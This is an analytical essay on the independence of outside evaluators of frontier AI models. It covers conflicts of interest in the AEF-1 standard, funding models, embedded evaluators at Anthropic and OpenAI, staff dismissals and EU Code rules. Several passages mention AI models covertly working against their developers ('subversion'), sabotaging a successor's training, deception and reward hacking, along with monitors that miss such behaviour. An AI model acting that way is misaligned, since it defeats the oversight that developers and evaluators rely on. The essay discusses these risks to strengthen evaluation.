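Many of the same people were involved in all three documents. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz, who chairs the Forum, as the first author of AEF-1. He also signed the letter and contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that its staff contributed to AEF-1 too, and METR uses the standard to describe its own work. Evaluators know better than most what can go wrong, so it makes sense for them to help write the rules, but they may be more lenient about ties they have themselves. The letter forbids significant commercial business, which few non-profits have, yet it has no specific rule about shared donors, free credits or former employees.

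### Gaps in AEF-1

Bak-Coleman, a researcher and critic of the Forum, argues that AEF-1 leaves large loopholes. His strongest evidence is about employment. The checklist question is whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the developer last month, or has an offer to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

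This gap has already affected what readers learn. One of the people credited in METR's Frontier Risk Report had recently left OpenAI, which the report assessed, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the departure. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was no, although an evaluator was discussing a job there. Bak-Coleman learned of those talks because METR disclosed them, which the question did not require.

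AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A job offer is such a conflict, and a recent job may be one, so the standard is stricter than its checklist. But the rule leaves each evaluator to decide what is relevant, and one who is short of time will probably answer only the questions on the form.

Bak-Coleman is also right about competitors. AEF-1 rules out control by the "system provider" (the developer under test). A rival developer could control the evaluator without breaking that rule, although the evaluator would have to disclose the rival's shares. The evaluators' letter closes most of this gap by excluding evaluators that any frontier developer owns or governs, but it might still permit a small stake such as the one Anthropic bought in Goodfire. The American Heart Association and the American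 College of Cardiology instead let people with ties to a competing drug company join their discussions but not vote on the recommendations concerned.

His other objections are that AEF-1 is lenient about relatives, friends and colleagues, that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard cannot stop a developer from using future access to pressure evaluators. A few more checklist questions would address most of these problems. They could cover jobs and consulting in the past four years, current job talks, shares held by close relatives, and major donors' investments. More questions cannot solve the problem of future access, because every evaluator who wants to test the next model has that conflict.

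Bak-Coleman goes further than his evidence when he calls the evaluations "clearly captured". He shows that the ties exist, but not that any of them altered a finding. He would probably reply that this misses the point, because he also cares whether the public can see evaluators as legitimate. He compares them with charities funded by oil or tobacco companies and asks whether an intermediary non-profit would reassure anyone. He also expects defenders to say that the billionaires have given their stakes to charity and that former employees have sold their shares. Those facts, if true, would weaken the financial conflict but not the personal ones. People involved in the Forum responded to his first article by pointing him to AEF-1, which he criticised in his second.

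### Accenture and Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, the day the evaluators published their letter, Anthropic announced an arrangement that does not meet one of the letter's conditions. Under the arrangement, described in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's Faculty would work inside Anthropic to test its models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

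Anthropic and Accenture already had a close commercial relationship. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture sells advice on how to use Claude while Faculty tests whether Claude is safe. If Faculty found a serious danger, Accenture would have to explain it to its clients.

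Accenture's size favours its independence, because evaluation fees from Anthropic are probably a small share of its income. It also does not depend on Claude alone. It announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, as Constellation Research reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Accenture has a reason to evaluate models carefully, since clients might blame it for recommending one that turned out to be unsafe. But its work with OpenAI also ties it commercially to a competitor of Anthropic, and clients can only blame it for dangers that become known.

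Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic says that no settled system for funding independent evaluation exists, and that in the long term the money should come from governments or from a pool. The agreement is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. Anthropic was also discussing similar work that non-profits, including METR, would fund themselves.

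Anthropic deserves credit for naming the weakness, but pooled funding would solve only half of the problem. Even if the fees came from elsewhere, Accenture would still sell services based on Claude. Faculty's tests can be useful where others can repeat them, but readers have less reason to rely on its judgement that a risk is acceptable, at least until the companies show how they separate the evaluation from the rest of the business.

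### METR and its access

METR has none of Accenture's business interests. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for risk assessments, but it acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. It uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing them would affect more of its work than a single report.

METR's risk assessments mostly depend on cooperation from AI companies. Of the 22 assessments it lists, METR describes 19 as partnerships and three as having had no company involvement. All three concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download and run without permission.

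METR has still published findings that the companies giving it access probably did not welcome. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data even after the critical review of May 2026. METR then concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR published this conclusion in early November, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month.

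This is better evidence of METR's independence than Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement, quoted by ETV Bharat, that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", because it shows that at least one developer invited a critical evaluator back. But METR is unusually well known, and Anthropic would have attracted attention by dropping it. A small evaluator on its first contract has no such protection. Published criticism also doesn't show what METR chose not to test, or whether it would have criticized a company it did not depend on more strongly.

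### Who controls what an evaluation needs

Adan and colleagues offer a way to compare evaluators who depend on others for computing power and access. They distinguish design authority (deciding what to test and how) from infrastructure authority (controlling the computing power, data, money and model access the test requires). They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but free credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them.

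Adan and colleagues applied this to twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. They rated the independence of Sunbird AI in Uganda as high because it paid for its computing with a foundation grant. Lelapa AI in South Africa controlled the design of its evaluation but used free credits from Microsoft, and they rated its independence as partial. Across the twelve projects, they rated no evaluator that had only design authority above partial.

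Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, because they treat the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for statistical analysis. The study shows how evaluators can design a test freely and still be unable to run it again the next year, but it does not show that evaluators who used free credits reported anything false.

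Public money alone does not solve the problem. Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by government AI institutes from ten members of an international network. The institutes that led each test ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third test, but the records do not show it running a model in any test it joined. They do not show Canada running one either, so national wealth does not explain the pattern.

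Adan and colleagues judge an evaluator's independence by whether it can choose its targets without the provider's approval, publish freely, continue its work from one model to the next, and attack a model without risking its access. They did not assess METR, but it has both strengths and weaknesses by these criteria. Donations let it hire staff and plan ahead, and it can test open models whenever it likes. But more funding would not let it choose to test an unreleased model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

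### Who could pay instead

Evaluators could get their money from at least five sources, which create different conflicts.

| Source of money | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The developer under test | Work can start at once | The developer can replace a critical evaluator |
| A voluntary pool of developers | No evaluator has to depend on a single client | Developers can leave the pool or influence how it spends |
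| A compulsory levy on developers | A developer cannot stop paying after a bad report | A badly run levy body could favour the wrong evaluators for years |
| Philanthropy | Evaluators need no money from developers | Donors may own stakes in developers or have strong views about AI, and grants end |
| The state | Evaluators can work without commercial pressure | Budgets and priorities change with the government |

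Cost need not be an obstacle. If a moderately thorough audit costs a little over $1 million, in line with the guess by Brundage and colleagues, auditing six developers once a year would cost somewhat more than $6 million in total. Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its work with Accenture. More intensive audits would cost more, but developers could probably afford those too.

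A funding pool helps only if developers do not control it. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a proposal for independent testing, recommends that no evaluator depend on a single funder and that developers hold no board seats. Otherwise, developers could tacitly agree to withhold funding from an evaluator that troubles them all. Even a well-governed voluntary pool is vulnerable if one large member can threaten to leave.

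A levy is closer to what worked in Gujarat because the developer must pay regardless of what the auditor finds. It requires a law, and whoever spends the money must know enough to choose good evaluators. Philanthropy can move faster and has paid for much of the existing expertise, but Adan and colleagues warn that short projects sustain evaluation poorly because the staff and equipment may disappear when the grant ends. Government funding suits work that requires secret information, though a government eager to promote its AI industry may also prefer a particular result.

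The best arrangement would probably combine a levy with some philanthropy, so that evaluators could pursue questions that interest neither developers nor the government. Even then, as long as developers alone decide who may test an unreleased model, they could use access as a reward.

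## What do embedded evaluators change?

Embedding evaluators in a developer is meant to combine an insider's access with an outsider's independence. Every agreement so far has limited the evaluators' access or their independence.

Apollo Research gives two reasons, besides warning signs that may disappear during training, why testing a finished model is not enough. A developer's staff may use a model for months before release, and a misaligned model could do harm during those months, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. An evaluator who only queries the final version sees neither the internal use nor the controls. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the METR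 employee who found unnoticed weaknesses in a developer's monitoring could hardly have done so from outside.

### What each level of access supports

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with a model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It then combines model access and information into three access levels (ALs).

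| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | What an evaluator can conclude | Where it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box (answers only, sometimes with the model's written reasoning) | Minimal | Whether basic tests reveal a danger or a weakness, with little basis for ruling one out | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box (some inner workings) | Substantial | How capable the model is and where its weak points are, with more confidence | A model much more capable than the last |
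| AL3 | White-box (all inner workings, with fine-tuning) | Comprehensive | How large the risk is, probably as accurately as current methods allow | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. With black-box access (AL1), an evaluator would have to ask about 3,000 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that answer at least once. With grey-box access (AL2), the evaluator may be able to read log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to write each possible next fragment of text. The evaluator can use these to calculate the chance of the answer without waiting for it to appear. The calculation covers only the exact wording the evaluator thought of, so ordinary testing is still needed.

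The amount of time evaluators have also matters. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators may get no access before release, less than a week, or more than 20 business days. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design new tests for what they find and repair tests that fail. The extra time can raise their estimate of a model's danger, but it can also lower it, because a hurried evaluator may mistake a fault in the test for a dangerous skill.

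These levels describe access to a model. Embedded evaluators also want access to the company, including its internal records, its incident reports and the people who know what has gone wrong recently. An evaluator could have full white-box access to a model and still not know that the company had switched off a monitor. Conversely, METR can read a great deal about how Anthropic manages risk but may not see the architecture of its models.

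### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an early trial of such access. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, went to OpenAI's offices. They had agreed on two days, but according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, the work took six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

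Under the original plan, the researchers would have had to write their report from an incomplete record. They could tell that some transcripts were missing only after seeing others. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visit and supplying the rest, but it could have refused, and the researchers could have done little except report the gap.

Even six days were too few for three people to read the material themselves. Mother Jones reports that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which the three said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong or overconfident. Limited time therefore affected the quality of the findings as well as their number.

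OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, stood by their findings, and praised the access OpenAI had eventually given them. But they disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

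Few evaluators have admitted so plainly that wanting future access affected how they wrote. The admission does not show that the report was misleading, since the researchers may have softened only its tone. Readers can't tell, because they haven't seen what the researchers would have written without that worry. Incomplete transcripts had already limited the researchers' access before this worry weakened their independence in writing up the findings.

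### The September pledges and the dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed these commitments but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight in decisions.

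The companies' lawyers and negotiators were more cautious than their chief executives. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it would reserve the right to approve new evaluators' reports until the two sides knew each other better. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

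The developers' main fear is that evaluators will carry trade secrets to a rival. Both companies may soon sell shares to the public, and much of their value lies in knowing how to train a better model. Charnock and colleagues point out that people who review several companies may unintentionally transfer what they have learned. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and details of how safeguards fail could help an attacker. Supervising evaluators also takes staff away from other work.

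According to The Indian Express, the measures under discussion included having a developer's employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded in one company from working in another at the same time. Both measures would protect secrets but weaken the evaluation somewhat. An employee is less likely to admit a mistake when a colleague from the legal or security team is in the room. The ban would be tolerable if it applied to individuals, because METR could send a different team to each company. If it applied to organisations, no embedded evaluator could compare developers, and each of the few qualified groups would have to choose a single developer.

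Charnock and colleagues suggest milder measures from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, rooms where evaluators can read documents but not take them away, and logs of which files evaluators opened. These measures leave evaluators free to look, although the developer can infer from the logs what they suspect. The measures don't determine what evaluators may publish.

### METR inside Anthropic

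On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. This access roughly matches that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

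METR's staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Excluding customer data protects people outside the company, and most evaluations don't need it. Excluding architecture could matter more, because a design change can affect whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached an answer. Excluding privileged information is easy to justify in principle, but a company that routes awkward discussions through its lawyers can keep those discussions from evaluators.

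METR is so far alone in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review.
- Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public.
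- The third tier combines similar publication rights with access close to an employee's.

The tiers let a new evaluator earn trust, but Anthropic decides who has earned it. A first-tier evaluator that hopes for promotion has a reason to please Anthropic, which can also block its report at that stage. Anthropic could weaken this incentive by publishing the criteria for promotion and letting someone else judge whether an evaluator has met them.

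In METR's tier, Anthropic can redact narrowly defined categories of information but has no veto. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction without revealing what was in it. Readers then at least know that something is missing and whether METR agrees with its removal. METR (2026) did something similar in its earlier review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6. It read Anthropic's unredacted text, judged the redactions against four criteria, and tried to mark where its own conclusions drew on non-public evidence.

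Even narrow categories can contain the most important evidence, as they did in METR's November study of AI research at Anthropic. Under such terms, METR still has access and is free to reach its own conclusion, but outsiders are much less able to check that conclusion.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. Each has a separate agreement and a defined task.

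Apollo will send six people for four months to look for "subversion", in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. According to the blog thezvi, which quotes the terms at length, they will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that a model's reasoning would reveal it. One clear counterexample could refute the third claim, but finding none in four months would support it only weakly. Apollo plans to publish one report on training and another on tests, internal use and detection.

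Apollo will see relevant code and data and can query versions of a model saved during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo will receive results from reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), including the rewards and the available reasoning. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

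METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. It had wanted to survey misalignment much more broadly, with nearly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but they have not yet decided what it will cover.

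Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, examining how well the company's own alignment evaluations detect behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment. OpenAI approves the staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

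Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but is not allowed to publish any results about such models. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. For internal models, Transluce will therefore work much like an internal audit function. The ban on publishing these results is a serious limit, since risks from internal use were one of the main arguments for embedding evaluators. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, which would give Transluce broader access and information on how results affect release decisions.

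Goodfire will use its tools for interpreting a model's inner workings to monitor training, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes, although it will also publish some of what it learns. The blogger behind thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, which is a fair description. The blog also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but helping to repair a model leaves it badly placed to evaluate that model independently.

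### What employees say

The greatest advantage of working inside a company may be that an evaluator can ask employees questions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She thought only two of OpenAI's four assessors could really talk to staff, and noted that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system.

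OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

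Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor failed for a week. If the monitor's logs fall within the agreed scope, Apollo can check them and publish. Otherwise, it needs OpenAI's confirmation before publishing. Some rule like this is reasonable, because an employee may be mistaken and a careful auditor would look for a second source anyway, but here that source may be the company under assessment. If the engineer is not on the approved list, Apollo would also have to tell OpenAI about the contact, so the engineer cannot raise the problem privately.

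OpenAI replied to its critics that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more people and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

| | Anthropic with METR (October 2026) | OpenAI's first phase (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Six people from Apollo for four months, Transluce for six weeks, METR and Goodfire |
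| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A separate task for each assessor |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, records and tools that OpenAI agrees are needed |
| What stays closed | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack and material outside the agreed scope |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI selects the staff, and Apollo needs confirmation or other evidence before it publishes what they say |
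| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, and Transluce cannot report on internal-only models |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to employee-like access and to Amodei's promise about publication. Its arrangement with SecureBio does not, because Anthropic must approve the report and so has editorial control over it. OpenAI has kept part of its promise of editorial independence, because Apollo and Transluce can reach unwelcome conclusions and explain what OpenAI made them leave out. It has not kept Altman's promise of employee-like access, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presents the phase as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a weaker voluntary agreement that it signed later in September.

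The narrower terms are still an improvement on testing a finished model for a few days. Apollo, for example, will see the rewards that shaped a model's behaviour, which questioning the model could not reveal. OpenAI's assessors have less access than METR does at Anthropic, but all except Goodfire keep a fair amount of independence in their conclusions.

### Can six people cover a company?

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that embedded evaluators with an employee's access also face an employee's volume of documents, and will spend most of their time keeping up. In his experience of security audits, two auditors of a large organisation find real problems in the areas they reach, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". Others quoted in the article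 were more enthusiastic, but none addressed this point.

Embedded evaluators who can read only some of a company's records are more likely to find common problems than rare ones. Suppose a company has 100,000 internal records that might bear on risk, and each of six evaluators can read 25 a day. In 20 working days they can read 3,000, or 3 per cent. If a problem has left traces in 100 records and the evaluators choose at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of reading at least one of them. If it has left traces in only 10, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. Six evaluators can therefore learn a good deal about a company's habits, but they may well miss a rare event, which in AI could be the one that matters.

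An employee who knows where the problems are can tell evaluators where to look and save them weeks, so OpenAI's restrictions on conversations hinder evaluators more than they may seem to. AI agents can search far more records than people can, but the Hugging Face inquiry showed that their work still needs a lot of checking. A small team should say which areas it examined, so that readers do not assume the others are free of problems.

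### Closeness and the threat of withdrawal

People who share an office with a company's staff may come to see its problems as the staff see them. Factory auditors who return to a plant tend to report slightly fewer violations, and embedded evaluators spend far more time than factory auditors with the people they assess. The evaluators' organisations may also have other ties to the company. Apollo Research says it has already worked with OpenAI to test methods meant to prevent scheming, so it may now have to judge training that uses methods it helped to develop or test. Accenture, which has evaluators at Anthropic, also sells services built on Claude.

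Evaluators could rotate their staff to keep them from growing too close to the developer, but newcomers need time to learn how a developer works, and evaluation organisations have few qualified people. Alternatively, someone who has never worked inside the developer could review each draft. This reviewer might notice where the evaluators had accepted an explanation too easily, but could see only the evidence that the developer allowed to be shared externally.

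Developers can also end or decline to renew an arrangement. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR's and Redwood's admission about the Hugging Face report supports her claim. The risk is probably greater at OpenAI for now, because Apollo and Transluce are on short pilots and hope for more access later.

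Transluce has some protection. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go to the committee directly. It will also report publicly what OpenAI refused, so being obstructive would do some damage to the company's reputation. However, the committee is part of OpenAI, the organisation being assessed, and neither Transluce nor the public can make it rule in Transluce's favour.

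### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, between the pledges and the first contracts, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face inquiry, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. The three published a letter on 8 October, which Forlini (2026) describes in detail in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

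Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI told her it dismissed her for opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed that access when she asked. In their letter, the three warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access.

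OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each of the three researchers had broken policy more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

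Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations. It may have good reasons, since companies seldom discuss individual dismissals. The three also have an obvious interest in having their own version believed. One of their fears proved partly unfounded when OpenAI signed an agreement with METR about six weeks later. The three regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise".

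Korbak's dismissal can discourage other employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI was right to dismiss him. An engineer deciding whether to tell an evaluator about a failed monitor knows that OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact and that he blames his conversations with METR. Unless the engineer also knows what Korbak did wrong, if anything, the safe choice is to say little. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing the case by writing down what staff may tell an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules. Private interviews of the kind METR proposed would also help, but only if the company does not learn who said what.

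### How far the comparison with banks holds

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Like these inspectors, METR's evaluators work inside the company, read internal records, talk to staff, follow problems over time, and have to keep much of what they see secret.

Krell thinks Anthropic compares poorly with large banks, which have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He suggests admitting more evaluators as Anthropic's models become more capable, which could narrow the gap. Evaluators would need longer to develop procedures, and would have to do so while the models they examine keep changing.

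The difference in authority is more fundamental. A bank examiner works for a regulator, which can demand records and order a bank to correct a fault. METR can do neither, and Anthropic could read a critical report and change nothing. METR's one advantage is that it can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners normally keep theirs confidential. Without legal powers, METR relies on public criticism. A bank also cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

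## What do laws and standards require of auditors?

Most evaluators of frontier models work by invitation, as METR does at Anthropic, but lawmakers have begun to change this. The European Union expects outsiders to evaluate the most advanced models, with two exceptions, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits starting in 2028. California has set rules for auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one. The rules differ in whether and when a developer must use an outsider, who chooses that outsider, what qualifies them, and what happens if the developer cannot find one.

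### Evaluators under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's most detailed rules for evaluators are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025; GPAI means general-purpose AI). Signing the Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to a statement by the experts who led the drafting, on a Future of Life Institute website. Developers that do not sign must comply by other means. The Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk". The chapter specifies four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people.

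The Code's standards for evaluation teams apply to a developer's own staff as well as to outsiders. Each team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk it is testing for. The Code gives three examples of suitable qualifications:

- a relevant PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience
- having designed or developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
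- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

Any one of these can be enough, and a developer can argue for others because the list is only indicative. The second is probably the best evidence of skill in evaluation, since other people can examine the method. The first is weaker, because a biologist with a PhD may never have tested a model. The Code partly addresses this by applying the requirement to the team as a whole, so the biologist would need colleagues who know how to run the test.

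Teams must also have enough access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, access includes the model's inner workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, which is five times as long as SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model, so trying a few simple prompts would not be enough if the likely attackers have better tools.

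Outside evaluators must also have significant expertise in the risk and experience evaluating models, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets they see. They must be independent, which the Code defines as having "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer or its subsidiaries and associates. The developer may not control their conclusions or recommendations, and contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should help prevent such control.

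This definition rules out "dependence", so an evaluator can accept a fee if it does not depend on it. A large consulting firm might therefore qualify where a small one with a single client would not. Free computing credits are harder to classify. The Code requires developers to give evaluators enough computing power, so using it for an evaluation can hardly count as dependence, but relying on the same developer's credits for all of one's other research might. The definition also does not exclude an evaluator that a rival developer owns, a gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard.

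The definition covers control over what evaluators conclude but does not mention control over what they publish. A developer could therefore argue that an evaluator is independent even if it needs the developer's approval to publish, as SecureBio does at Anthropic. The Code is clearer about secret test questions. Developers may not store or analyse what evaluators send to the model, or its answers, without the evaluators' express permission. This turns what was often an informal promise into a commitment, although evaluators would still find it hard to check that developers have kept it.

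### When a developer can go without outsiders

Under the Code, a developer does not need an outside evaluator for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think it unsafe.

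The new model must then meet three conditions. It must not create any materially different way for the harm to happen. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must not know of any other difference, such as in architecture or safeguards, that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

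This exception makes sense for a minor update, since evaluators are scarce and their time is better spent on models with new abilities. Its weakness is that the developer runs the benchmarks and makes the comparison. Quick tests can miss a dangerous skill, and the developer could then skip the external evaluation that might have found it. The Code limits this risk by requiring a safety margin for uncertainty.

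It also seems to prevent small increases from adding up. Suppose each new model scores 1 per cent higher than the last on a biology test, and the developer treats each increase as negligible. After 20 models, the score would be about 22 per cent higher. But a model that skipped part of the full assessment cannot normally serve as the next reference, so the developer has to keep comparing new models with one that completed it. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the missing assessments.

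The second exception applies when a developer looks for qualified outside evaluators and fails to appoint any. The developer must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If the evaluation takes another 20 business days, the developer has to start the search at least eight weeks before the evaluation needs to end, and earlier to leave time to negotiate a contract.

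A developer that finds no qualified evaluators can still release the model, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. That uncertainty should matter most for a model just below a danger threshold. The exception is hard to avoid while few people can do the work, because without it a shortage of evaluators could block a fairly harmless model. But it does not distinguish between a developer that found no qualified evaluators and one that offered terms no good evaluator would accept, and the regulator would need to see the offers to tell them apart.

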